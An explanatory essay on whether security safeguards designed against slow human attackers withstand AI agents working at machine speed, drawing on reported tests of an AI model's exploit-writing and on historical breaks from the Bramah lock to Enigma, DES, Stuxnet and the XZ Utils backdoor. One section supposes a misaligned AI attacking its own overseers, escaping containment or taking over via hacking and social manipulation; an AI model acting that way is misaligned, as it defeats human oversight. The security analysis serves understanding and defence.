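# Can human-built safeguards withstand an AI attacker that works at machine speed?

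## What is being asked, and about which attacker?

Computer security means preventing people and programs from using a computer system in ways its owner has not allowed, such as reading private records or moving money. For most of the field's history, the attackers were people. They could work on only a few problems at once, they got bored, and the skilled ones were scarce and expensive. Some attackers now use AI agents, which are language models connected to tools. An agent can plan and carry out many steps without a person directing each one, and it can search for weaknesses, write attack code and compose deceptive messages much faster than a person can. The question is how much of the protection from safeguards built against human attackers depended on those attackers being slow.

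### The vocabulary

An apartment building can illustrate most of the terms. A *safeguard* is any technical, physical or procedural measure meant to stop people from doing what they have no permission to do. The electronic lock on the street door is a safeguard, and so is the rule that the concierge phones a resident before sending a visitor up. A *vulnerability*, or flaw, is a weakness that an attacker can use, such as a lock that opens for any card whose number ends in 7, or a concierge who skips the phone call when the lobby is busy. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, many of which cover procedures and internal controls as well as code.

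An *exploit* is a working method, usually code, that turns a vulnerability into an effect the attacker wants. For the faulty lock, it would be a blank card with the right kind of number written on it. The flaw is a *zero-day* as long as the lock's maker does not know about it or has not yet repaired it. Once the maker publishes corrected software, called a *patch*, the flaw is an *n-day*, meaning that it is publicly known or already fixed by the maker but still open in every building whose manager has not installed the patch. The time between the patch's publication and its installation on a given lock is the *patch window*. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to n-days, partly because a patch shows an attacker where the flaw was.

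The intruder may be able to avoid the lock by carrying a large parcel and telling the concierge that the family on the fourth floor is expecting him. This is *social engineering*, getting past a safeguard by deceiving or pressuring a person who has permission to pass it. The definitions in NIST's *social engineering* entry mostly concern tricking someone into revealing information such as a password, though one also covers gaining access and committing fraud. Most people have met social engineering as a fake message from a bank, which NIST's *phishing* entry classes as a digital form of it.

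### Friction and barriers

*Friction* is protection that comes from making an attack slow, tedious or expensive. A *barrier* is protection that holds regardless of the attacker's effort, as long as its stated assumptions are true.

A keypad with a four-digit code has 10,000 possible codes. A person who tries one every five seconds needs about fourteen hours to get through them all, and would be noticed long before finishing. A device that tries a thousand codes a second needs ten seconds. The keypad provides only friction, which protects against slow guessing but not fast guessing. A digital key made of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a billion machines, each trying a trillion keys a second, would need roughly eleven billion years to try every one. Such a key is a barrier to guessing, provided that it really is random, the cipher has no mathematical shortcut, and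 nobody with a copy of the key gives it away.

Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *Levels of Friction* that people do something far less when even an easily solved obstacle stands in the way, and that various arrangements may break when AI removes such obstacles. Computer security has plenty of this friction too. Carlini and colleagues, who tested the model Mythos Preview for its developer, Anthropic, expect trouble for measures whose "security value comes primarily from friction rather than hard barriers", because a model working at scale gets through the tedious steps quickly.

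Barriers and friction are harder to tell apart than they seem. One of the article's examples of a hard barrier is address randomisation, in which an operating system places its core code and data at unpredictable locations in memory, so that an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know what he is overwriting. Yet the same article describes a case in which Mythos Preview used one flaw to get around the randomisation and further flaws to take over the machine. The randomisation assumed that the attacker could not learn the locations, and the first flaw made that assumption false. So it seems wrong to sort safeguards permanently into barriers that are safe and friction that will fail. Assessing a barrier means examining what it assumes and how hard it would be for a fast searcher to make that assumption fail.

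### What "robust" could mean

In the strictest sense, a safeguard is robust if nobody can break it. Speed then doesn't help an attacker break it directly, though it still helps in searching for a false assumption that the safeguard relies on. Few safeguards meet this standard, and those that come close usually protect something narrow, such as the contents of one message.

A much more common reading is that breaking the safeguard costs more than it is worth. Suppose an attacker stands to gain a sum V, succeeds with probability p and spends c on the attempt. Leaving aside the risk of arrest, the attack pays when pV is greater than c. A safeguard that is robust in this sense can therefore stop being robust, without any change to the safeguard itself, if c falls. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview combined known flaws into a working exploit for the Linux operating system in under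 a day for under $2,000. Turning a single published flaw into an exploit historically took a skilled researcher days to weeks. If the researcher's time would have cost, say, $20,000, a target worth $10,000 to a thief was safe, but it no longer is once the exploit costs $2,000. The formula is less useful for attackers who are not after money. A government that wants one particular file may put V very high, and the cost of an attack never protected that file well.

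The remaining possibility is that the safeguard breaks, but someone notices and contains the break before it does serious harm. Detection and response together must take less time than the attacker needs to do the damage, so speed helps the attacker here in a different way, by leaving the defender less time to react. IEEE's *Social Engineering (security)* describes companies that require several people to authorise a wire transfer and that confirm unusual requests through a separate channel, which limits the loss after an attacker has fooled one employee. Cloudflare's *Defend against frontier cyber models* similarly argues that in software, the architecture around a flaw matters more than how fast the patch arrives, though Cloudflare sells security services and so has an interest in that conclusion.

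Whether safeguards can withstand an AI attacker therefore depends on how the question is read. A company might have no unbreakable safeguards and be worth attacking at the new prices, yet still withstand an attack because it catches intruders early.

### Four properties of the attacker

"Machine speed" is shorthand for several things that usually arrive together and affect safeguards differently.

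One is how quickly the attacker completes each step, such as reading a file, testing an idea or writing a message. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview took hours to write exploits that expert testers said would have taken them weeks.

Another is the number of copies working at once, which can defeat a safeguard that speed alone cannot. Suppose a bank blocks a card after three wrong codes. A faster guesser gains nothing, since he still has three chances in 10,000. But an attacker whose copies each try three codes on one of a million different cards can expect to open about 300 of them, if the codes are random. The limit protects each customer quite well and the bank rather badly. (The bank can respond by counting wrong codes across all its cards, which is a different safeguard.)

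The cost per attempt also matters. In the Anthropic tests, a thousand runs against OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but the fair figure is the cost of the whole search because, as the testers point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

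Finally, persistence is the willingness to continue after failing and to look where success seems unlikely. Human reviewers skip old code because they assume somebody must have checked it, while an agent told to examine every important file will include the old ones.

An AI that can keep making attempts with little effort can reasonably try an attack that would be foolish for a person. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a thousand, ten attempts give about a 1% chance of success and a thousand give about 63%.

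The formula overstates the attacker's chances, though. Copies of one model tend to try the same things, so their attempts are not independent. Carlini and colleagues gave each agent a different file partly to avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times. And p may be zero or close to it. The same team ran several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, and found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network. The model could not turn any of those flaws into a working remote exploit, which the team attributes to the kernel's layered defences.

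These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and outsiders could not easily check them because the company gave access to only about 50 organisations, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute did test the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

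### Speed is not insight

None of the four properties requires the attacker to be cleverer than a good human attacker. A rough test is whether a competent, patient human team would have found the same way in, given enough years. If so, speed, copies, low cost and persistence are enough to explain the attacker's success. If no human team would ever have found it, the attacker had superior insight.

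The limited evidence points mostly to the former. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI has so far mainly accelerated or scaled existing methods of attack. That report appeared in February, before Mythos Preview, but Carlini and colleagues similarly say that their own model found new flaws and used some new combinations, while the underlying techniques were well understood. This does little to reassure them, since most human attackers also reuse known techniques.

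The arguments for worry differ in whether they require insight or only speed. Speed alone is enough to argue that attackers will exploit known vulnerabilities before owners install the patches, that defences which rely on being tedious to get past will weaken, or that criminals will send convincing personal messages to millions of people who were never worth an hour of a fraudster's time. The claim that an AI system will break a cipher that has defeated every mathematician, or talk its way past a guard whom no human could persuade, depends on insight, so evidence of fast searching supports it only weakly.

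### Who is attacking

So far the attacker has been a person using an AI system, but it could also be an AI system acting against the people who contain it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates misuse, in which people deliberately direct AI systems to cause harm, from misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

For safeguards, the main difference is where the attacker starts. A criminal's agent has to break in from outside, while a contained system already runs on the defender's computers, has legitimate access to whatever its work requires, and may know something about how people watch it. The threat of prison restrains some criminals but has no obvious counterpart for a contained system. One model can raise both concerns. Most discussion of Mythos Preview had been about who might misuse it, but the Institute for Security and Technology's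 *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* treats it as a system that might escape control. Grey and Segerie acknowledge that the categories also overlap. For example, a person may direct an agent to do one thing, and the agent may break into something else along the way.

### Where the question comes from

Security designers have long assumed a capable enemy. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) summarises the famous one: the enemy should be able to steal the whole system without causing trouble, so all the security must lie in the key, which users can change. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the principle as "the enemy knows the system". The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* justifies the assumption on the grounds that cipher systems inevitably fall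 into enemy hands.

Kerckhoffs assumed that the enemy knows how a cipher works, but his first requirement was only that it be "substantially, if not mathematically, undecipherable". A cipher would therefore pass if breaking it took too long, and how long is too long depends on who is doing the work. Many later safeguards also rely on the attacker's limited time. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that the limits developers place on AI models to prevent their misuse in attacks depend on assumptions about the attacker's resources and abilities, and that these assumptions become less reliable as agents improve. Asking about machine speed extends Kerckhoffs's principle, so that the designer relies on neither the enemy's ignorance nor his limited time.

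The worry that AI systems might themselves be the attackers has a separate source. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers which abilities would let a machine far more intelligent than humans take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six: amplifying its own intelligence, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The machine could use hacking to steal money, hardware and infrastructure, and both hacking and social manipulation to escape human control. Bostrom calls these abilities "superpowers" and means them relative to the other agents around, so a machine that hacks superbly does not have the hacking superpower if defenders have equally good machines.

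The university reconstruction *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* bases his conclusion on the premise that a superintelligent system could bring any resources on earth, including humans, under its control. Whether that is true depends on insight, strategy and much else besides fast hacking. But AI systems can have very uneven skills, as the reading group's summary notes, and one that is good at hacking and mediocre at the other five skills could still get past many safeguards.

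## How were systems believed secure broken?

Between 1851 and 2024, attackers got past six safeguards that their owners had trusted, in some cases for decades. Most of what went wrong had one of four causes: the owner left a known weakness unrepaired, operated a sound design badly, relied on a false assumption about the safeguard's surroundings, or depended on someone whom an attacker deceived. Most of the cases involved more than one of these causes.

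### A known weakness left unrepaired

For decades the London lock-makers Bramah & Co. kept a padlock in their shop window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument to pick it. According to the article *Lock* in the 1860 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the inventor, Joseph Bramah, had declared that making such an instrument was not "within the range of art".

The padlock contained eighteen sliders, small metal strips that the key pushed in, each to its own depth. The barrel turned only when every slider was at the right depth. If each slider had ten possible depths, there would be 10¹⁸ combinations, and a person trying one a minute would need about two trillion years to try them all.

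That calculation assumes that a wrong combination gives the picker no clue about which sliders are right. But no workshop can make eighteen sliders that fit equally well, so when the picker twists the barrel, a few of them take most of the pressure. He can feel which ones, and can feel each come loose as it reaches the right depth. He can therefore set them one at a time, which takes at most 180 trials if there are ten depths.

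The American locksmith A. C. Hobbs opened the padlock this way in 1851, under an agreement supervised by arbitrators, so the failure was public at once. *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015) gives the time as 51 hours over 16 days, while the *Britannica* gives 19 hours.

Lock-pickers had used Hobbs's method on Bramah's locks before 1817, when one of Bramah's workmen added false notches to the sliders, which let the barrel turn slightly and then stop. The *Britannica* had described the method in its previous edition, roughly two decades before Hobbs used it. The false notches made picking slower, but a patient picker could still feel which sliders were wrong. The firm nevertheless kept advertising the locks as secure against picking.

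Bramah & Co. protested that only an experimenter could have had such free access to a lock and left an instrument in the keyhole throughout. The objection was reasonable, since a burglar would rarely have 16 days to work on a lock. But the company had offered 200 guineas to anyone who could pick the lock, and it paid the money.

### Sound designs badly operated

Early cash machines mostly checked a customer's PIN by encrypting the account number with a secret key and taking four digits from the result. Anyone who obtained that key could work out every account's PIN, so banks tried to ensure that nobody ever held it alone. For example, two officials would each carry one part of a new machine's own key to the branch. Ross Anderson explains in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) that banks wanted systematic fraud to require collusion between at least two employees.

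Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, interviewed former bank employees and criminals and found that most frauds did not involve breaking the encryption. The design depended on banks running it competently, and many did not. He estimated that a bank with 50,000 staff that issued cards and PINs through its branches could expect employees to steal them about twice every working day. The estimate is rough, since it equals the number of people such a bank would dismiss for any disciplinary reason. Banks could buy tamper-resistant hardware that hid the keys from their own programmers, but only 300 of at least 1,000 American processing centres had done so by late 1990. At one bank, a contractor lent managers a laptop to create a key they would share with VISA. The laptop recorded the key, and he later used that key to recover the bank's PIN key, which he said he did for fun. Anderson's 2015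 slides, *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*, add that banks printed full account numbers on receipts, which helped thieves who had watched a customer type the PIN.

The frauds consisted of many attacks over a period of years, so there is no single attack to time. They went on for so long partly because British banks told customers who reported "phantom withdrawals" that they were mistaken or lying, or that their relatives had robbed them. Money stolen by branch staff tended to disappear from machines near the victim's home, and the banks took this as proof of the customer's carelessness. The problem became public when about 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million. In June 1992 a minister had said that errors affected at most two of the three million transactions made each day. During the litigation, the official figure rose in stages to 1 in 34,000, and Anderson guessed 1 in 10,000. He was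 not neutral, because the plaintiffs had hired him as an expert, but each official revision moved closer to his estimate.

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee stores weapons-grade uranium for the United States. Its fences, sensors, cameras and armed guards were supposed to keep intruders from getting near the storage building unopposed. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and painted slogans on the building's outer wall. By most accounts they had been on the site for about two hours.

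The sensors raised alarms, but the design depended on guards responding promptly and seriously. The Energy Department's inspector general reported the following month that false alarms were frequent, that a camera covering the area had been out of order for about six months, and that officers who heard the activists hammering on the wall took them for maintenance workers. The camera's fault was known, but nobody had repaired it. The failure came to light immediately because the activists wanted publicity and waited for a guard to find them.

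### A false assumption about the surroundings

Engineers often protect industrial machinery by keeping its computers off every outside network, an arrangement called an air gap. The air gap at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant was supposed to prevent attackers on the internet from reaching the controllers, the small computers that run the centrifuges. Stuxnet, malicious software widely attributed to the United States and Israel, still reached the controllers.

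People carried laptops and USB sticks in and out of the plant, even if no cables connected it to the outside world. Langner (2013) argues in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that the attackers infected contractors, whose security was much weaker than the plant's, and that the contractors unknowingly brought the code past the guards. The security company Symantec calls its own attack scenario speculation, but its data fit this account. Each copy of Stuxnet recorded the computers it had passed through, and from 3,280 samples Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. An earlier version, which Symantec analysed in *Stuxnet 0.5*, spread through engineers' project files when people carried them on removable drives or shared them, for instance by email.

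Inside the plant, the early version defeated a second safeguard. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them to the control room while it tampered with the gas pressure. The operators would have seen normal readings on their screens and had no reason to doubt them.

The Stuxnet campaign lasted for years. In 2007 somebody submitted a sample of the early version to VirusTotal, a shared virus-scanning service, but no antivirus company understood what it was. A small Belarusian firm, VirusBlokAda, found a later, much more conspicuous version in June 2010. Langner thinks the early version might never have been discovered without the later one. He also concedes that the problems inspectors saw at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause, so the extent of the damage from Stuxnet is uncertain.

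The later version also exploited old weaknesses. One Windows flaw was already two years old. A security magazine had published details of another in April 2009, but Microsoft did not repair it until September 2010.

### An authorised person deceived

A SecurID token is a small device that displays a new code every minute, calculated from the time and a secret value stored inside it. A company that issues tokens expects that a thief with a stolen password still cannot log in without the current code. This protection depends on nobody else having the secret values. The manufacturer, RSA, held copies, and in 2011 intruders reached them through its office network.

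According to the account RSA published that April, the attack began with two emails sent to small groups of fairly junior employees under the subject line "2011 Recruitment Plan". The company's filter put the message in the junk folder, but one employee took it out and opened the attached spreadsheet. The spreadsheet used a zero-day in Adobe Flash to install a program that gave the intruders control of the computer. From there they moved to more valuable systems. RSA's security staff noticed the attack in progress, but too late to stop the theft. A copy of the email that researchers later found was dated 3 March, and RSA announced the breach on 17 March. In June it confirmed that attackers had used the stolen information against the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, and offered to replace customers' tokens.

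The deception in the XZ Utils case took much longer. XZ Utils is free software for compressing data, and many versions of the Linux operating system include it. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it in his spare time. Its users relied on the maintainer to be trustworthy and on other people, who could read the code, to spot anything malicious.

In late 2021 a contributor calling himself Jia Tan began submitting useful improvements. In 2022 several other accounts, which investigators now suspect were part of the same operation, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to share control of the project. He did, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing official releases. The release of 24 February 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on many Linux machines. The malicious code was in test files that no human could usefully read and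 in a build script that was in the release package but not the public code repository, so volunteers inspecting the repository were unlikely to find it.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor after noticing, while measuring something else, that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He published his findings on 29 March, before the main stable versions of Linux adopted the release. By then the operation had run for nearly two and a half years, and the backdoored code had been publicly available for five weeks. Nobody has established who Jia Tan was.

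### Which steps would a faster attacker shorten?

| Case | Main cause | What took the time | Effect of a faster attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bramah lock | Known weakness left unrepaired | Feeling for eighteen sliders | Large |
| Cash machines | Sound design badly operated | Getting at cards, PINs or keys | Small for thefts by staff |
| Y-12 | Sound design badly operated | Walking and cutting fences | None |
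| Natanz | False assumption about the surroundings | Writing and testing code, then waiting for a carrier | Large for the writing, small for the rest |
| RSA | Authorised person deceived | Getting from one computer to the secrets | Large |
| XZ Utils | Authorised person deceived | Earning a maintainer's trust | None for one attempt, large for many |

The labour in the Bramah case shrank as soon as somebody had done it once. Hobbs reopened the challenge lock three times within an hour in front of the arbitrators, and the writer in the *Britannica* later watched him open a newer Bramah lock, with eight sliders, in four minutes using a purpose-built tool. (The cases in which attackers handed the search itself to a machine belong to a later period.)

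Stuxnet is harder to judge. Symantec estimates that the full development cycle may have taken six months and five to ten core developers, and AI agents could presumably reduce that. But Langner argues that the attackers must have tested their code on working centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, because empty ones behave differently, and better programming would not make a rotor wear out faster in a test. However fast they programmed, the attackers also had to wait for someone to plug in a drive carrying the code. The first infection at one of the five organisations came between 12 hours and 28 days after a version was compiled, with a median of 26 days. Those figures exclude the time the code then took to reach the plant.

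Sending two emails took the intruders at RSA little work. It was harder to get from an ordinary employee's computer to the secret values before the security staff could react. The staff failed to stop human intruders in time, and they would have had less time against an attacker who took each step faster.

Speed would not have helped the activists at Y-12, and it would have helped a dishonest bank clerk only a little, because the clerk first had to get a job at the bank. Different banks made different mistakes, so speed might have helped a fraudster find out which mistakes each bank had made.

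The XZ operation depended on a wait that an attacker's speed cannot remove. If a maintainer wants to see a year of good work before he shares control, the attacker has to wait a year. But AI agents could do much of the work in that year, which is mostly writing decent improvements, answering messages and keeping several invented identities consistent. One operator could then run fifty such contributors in fifty projects. If each had an independent 2% chance of gaining control, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 64%, and the wait would be no longer than for a single attempt. The chances would not be fully independent, though, because fifty invented contributors leave more traces than one, and exposing any of them would make maintainers everywhere more suspicious, as the discovery of Jia Tan did.

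### Does everything fail in the end?

A list of famous break-ins includes only safeguards that failed, so it can't show how many others held or that attackers eventually break everything. Estimating how often safeguards fail would also require knowing how many attackers tried and gave up, but those attackers rarely publish their attempts. Defenders disclose little too. Anderson contrasts cryptography with aviation, where investigators publish the cause of every crash and pilots learn from it, while governments and banks hide their failures.

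That secrecy also hides successful attacks, which biases the record in the opposite direction. An early version of Stuxnet sat unrecognised in a public collection for years, and Freund might easily have ignored the half-second delay that led him to the xz backdoor. There may be many break-ins nobody has noticed, so the true failure rate could be higher or lower than the published cases suggest.

Victorian lock-picking is a partial exception, because the contests were public and newspapers reported failed attempts as well as successful ones. Churchill lists thirteen actual attempts to pick a lock in contests between 1817 and 1867. Seven failed, five succeeded (the losers disputed some of these), and in the other Hobbs claimed a success that the lock's maker denied. Churchill's list is a selection too, and competitors had commercial reasons to choose some challenges and avoid others. But even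 this small sample doesn't suggest that every lock could be picked quickly.

A system's survival doesn't prove much about its security either. Chubb's "detector" lock defeated challengers in 1824, 1832 and 1833, but Hobbs picked one within thirty minutes in 1851. The Bramah padlock went unpicked in the window for decades, mostly because few people tried. Price writes in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* that nobody did, though Churchill found one attempt, by a mechanic who gave up in 1817 after a week. The lock had therefore withstood about a week of serious effort before Hobbs tried it.

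The contests were also artificial, because they gave the picker more time than any burglar would have but forbade him to use force. The *Britannica* points out that thieves don't keep to the conditions of a challenge, and that a Bramah lock was easy to open by cutting off the front and pulling out the sliders. A contest result therefore didn't establish whether a lock was adequate for a shop door.

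"In the end" is also too vague to help anyone choose a safeguard. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each year of breaking a particular system. It will almost certainly fail within five centuries, but it has about a 67% chance of lasting forty years, which is longer than most computer systems remain in use. If attackers can make ten times as many attempts, each independent and as likely to succeed as before, the chance of lasting forty years drops to about 2%. If the chance per attempt is zero, more attempts make no difference. We can't determine from the historical record which of these descriptions fits a given safeguard.

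A single case is enough to show that an owner's confidence and a long run without known failures are poor evidence that a safeguard is strong. The cases also provide some evidence about where to look for weaknesses. Most cash machine thieves did not attack the encryption. The intruders at RSA stole the tokens' secret values instead of calculating them, and Stuxnet's makers, unable to forge a signature, used digital signing certificates stolen from two hardware companies. The weaknesses in these cases seem to have been in people, procedures and surrounding equipment rather than in the mathematics.

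Even that pattern may partly reflect which breaks became public, because people who break a cipher have good reason to keep quiet. Anderson recalls that German codebreakers read British naval codes early in the Second World War, using the same techniques Britain had used against Germany in the First.

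## What happened when attackers mechanised their search before?

Hobbs picked the Bramah padlock by hand. Later attackers built machines to search for them, and their results give some evidence of how a large jump in speed affects safeguards that people designed before it. In five well-documented cases between 1938 and 2008, mechanised search made some safeguards worthless and hardly affected others. How well a safeguard held up depended mostly on how fast the attacker's work grew as the defender added protection.

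### Enigma and the Bombe

Arthur Scherbius, who invented the Enigma cipher machine, expected enemies to get hold of one. According to an article from the US National Archives, he argued that even an enemy with the machine, a message and its enciphered form could not find the key, because nobody could try 6 billion or 100 trillion rotor positions.

The German military adopted the machine and added a plugboard, which swapped letters in pairs. When an operator typed a letter, current ran through the plugboard and then through three rotors, each of which replaced one letter with another. The current then ran back through the rotors and the plugboard to light a lamp. The right-hand rotor moved one step with every keystroke, so the same letter came out differently each time.

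Miller (2019), in *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma*, counts the Enigma machine's possible settings. The operator chose and ordered three of five rotors (60 ways), turned each to one of 26 starting positions (17,576 ways) and plugged in ten cables (150,738,274,937,250 ways). Together these give about 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings. A machine that tried ten settings a second would need about 500 billion years to try them all. Miller's own total is 676 times larger because he includes the adjustable rings on the rotors, but Pommerening notes in *Enigma* that the rings make little difference to a codebreaker.

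Almost all of that number comes from the plugboard. The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski seems to have been the first to see that some patterns in the messages depended only on the rotors, according to the mathematics department at SUNY Geneseo. German clerks sent each message's starting position twice, and Rejewski designed a machine, the *bomba*, that used the repetition. *Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024) reports that in 1938 the Poles were finding settings in two hours or less. Then the Germans added two rotors to the original three, which raised the number of possible rotor orders from 6 to 60. The Poles would have needed sixty linked copies of the Enigma instead of six, but could not build that many.

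Alan Turing, at the British codebreaking centre Bletchley Park, exploited a different weakness in German messages, their often predictable text. Codebreakers called a stretch of message whose wording they could guess a *crib*. In *Turing's Treatise on Enigma* (1999), a wartime manual that historians later published, Turing works through an example whose crib means "no additions to the preliminary report".

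In that message, E became A at both the second and the fifth place. The plugboard swapped E for an unknown letter, x, before the rotors, and swapped another unknown letter, y, for A after them. The rotors must therefore have turned x into y at both places. So a rotor position can be right only if some letter gives the same result at both places, and a codebreaker can check this without knowing any of the plugs.

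Turing found five such conditions in this crib, and the same x had to satisfy all of them. The Bombe, which he developed with the mathematician Gordon Welchman and the engineer Harold Keen, tested them electrically. Operators wired together its copies of the Enigma's rotors to match the crib, and current entered at one guess for x. At a wrong rotor position, the current nearly always reached all 26 possible values of x, which meant each one led to a contradiction. If the current did not reach all 26, the machine stopped and an operator wrote down the position. Each additional condition reduced the number of false stops by a factor of about 26. People had to check every stop, and Turing thought it hardly feasible to use a crib that gave more than five stops per rotor order. According to his table, a crib that linked ten letters produced about eleven false stops per rotor order if it gave two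 conditions, but fewer than one on average if it gave three.

The search no longer had to try every plugboard setting, which left 17,576 positions for each of 60 rotor orders, or about 1.05 million cases. At roughly a tenth of a second per case, one machine could check them all in a little over a day, and Britain eventually built about 210 Bombes. People then became the slow part of the process. Turing puts a run through one rotor order at about 25 minutes, while Wilcox reports that operators needed ten minutes to change the rotors and another 35 to 50 to set up the connections.

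Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, suspected that the Allies were reading his messages. The high command assured him that nobody could break Enigma, but in February 1942 he introduced a fourth rotor anyway. It multiplied the number of positions by 26, and together with a new code it kept the codebreakers at Bletchley Park from reading the submarines' messages for ten months. In December, helped by documents from a captured submarine, they discovered that submarines set the fourth rotor to a neutral position for weather reports, because the weather stations on shore could read only three-rotor messages. The codebreakers could then solve the three rotors in the usual way and try the 26 positions of the fourth separately, which added 26 tries to their work instead of multiplying it by 26.

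Wilcox writes that from the middle of 1943 only machines could break the submarine messages, and British and American engineers built four-rotor Bombes to do it. The Germans never restored Enigma's security for long. Extra rotors and the navy's stricter operating discipline both delayed the codebreakers by months, but neither removed the predictable text that the Bombe depended on.

### Guessing passwords

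A well-designed computer system stores a *hash* of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a calculation that is easy to perform and very hard to reverse. A thief who copies the file of hashes can't read the passwords, but he can guess one, hash the guess and check whether the result is in the file.

In *Password Security: A Case History* (1979), Morris and Thompson, who worked on Unix at Bell Laboratories, found that many real passwords could be guessed from dictionaries, lists of names and similar sources. In a passage that the security project Openwall quotes, they put the time for one guess at about 1.25 milliseconds. At that speed, trying all 309 million strings of six lower-case letters takes about four and a half days, and trying all 209 billion strings of eight takes about eight years. But trying a list of 250,000 words takes about five minutes,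 however long the words are.

The thief could also compare each hashed guess with every entry in the file, using almost no extra computation. Unix countered this with a *salt*, one of 4,096 values that the system mixes into the hash of each new password and stores beside it. A thief with a thousand accounts then had to hash each guess nearly 900 times, once for each different salt. Khalil's *Password Security* describes how attackers also save work by calculating a huge table of hashes in advance. The salt makes such a table 4,096 times larger. It does little to slow a thief who wants one particular account and has no precomputed table.

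Unix also made the hash slower by switching to DES, a standard cipher of the time, and running it 25 times for each password, according to UNC's lecture notes *Slower Encryption*. The salt also slightly altered the cipher's internal steps so that a thief could not use ready-made DES chips, according to *Security and like passwords*, a post in a Unix discussion group.

Running the cipher 25 times multiplies an attacker's work by 25, but also the work of every legitimate login. Khalil describes how vendors then kept strengthening their hashes while attackers brought in specialised hardware. By 1998, one machine could perform about 90 billion DES operations a second. If its builders had adapted it to salted Unix passwords, it could have tested about 3.6 billion guesses a second and tried all the eight-letter strings in a minute.

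If a password had been twelve characters chosen at random from the 95 on a keyboard, the machine would have needed nearly five million years to try every possibility. But Unix at the time used only the first eight characters, and the machine would have tried every combination of those in three weeks.

Limiting attempts also protects accounts. If a website accepts ten wrong passwords an hour for each account, an attacker gets 87,600 guesses a year per account, however fast his hardware is. The limit fails when he spreads guesses over many accounts, like the wrong codes spread over a million bank cards. It also fails once an attacker has copied the password file, because he can then check guesses on his own computer.

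Salting, slow hashing and attempt limits each restored some security, but none made a password safe if it was already on the attacker's list. This is one reason people are interested in login methods that replace passwords.

### A key that was too short

The 1998 machine was built to break the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's cipher. DES keys were 56 bits long, so there were 2⁵⁶, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, possible keys. Since at least 1977, cryptographers had discussed machines that would try them all. In a foreword to the book *Cracking DES*, Diffie (1998) cites papers on the idea from 1977, 1987 and 1993.

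The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF, a digital-rights group, built its machine in under a year for less than $250,000. The designers' page at Rambus describes more than 37,000 search units, which tested keys in parallel and passed the promising ones to an ordinary PC for a stricter test. In July 1998 the machine won a public contest by finding a DES key after 56 hours. EFF gives its speed as 88 billion keys a second and the designers give 92 billion. At 90 billion, the whole key space takes

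2⁵⁶ ÷ (9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 800,000 seconds ≈ 9.3 days.

On average, a search finds the key after four or five days, halfway through the possible keys. The winning run was fairly lucky because it had to search only about a quarter of them. According to EFF's *Cracking DES* page, six months later the machine and nearly 100,000 PCs on the internet found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

The remedy was a longer key. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key has 2⁷², or about 4.7 × 10²¹, times as many possibilities as a DES key. Even if an attacker had a machine a trillion times faster than EFF's, searching them all would take

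2¹²⁸ ÷ (9 × 10²²) ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁵ seconds ≈ 120 million years.

This requires the defender to use nine more bytes of key and a modest amount of computing. In 2001 the US government adopted a new standard, AES, with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits.

EFF's machine needed no stock phrase or careless operator and used no mathematical flaw in the cipher, so its success shows what speed alone can do. The calculation for 128 bits covers only this kind of attack, and it assumes that every key is equally likely. If a program derives its 128-bit key from a word in a 250,000-word dictionary by some quick calculation, a machine of EFF's speed could try all 250,000 possible keys in about three millionths of a second.

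### A worm that outran its responders

Slammer was a *worm*, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. It started spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 and took over machines running Microsoft's database software. Each infected machine sent copies of the worm to random internet addresses. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

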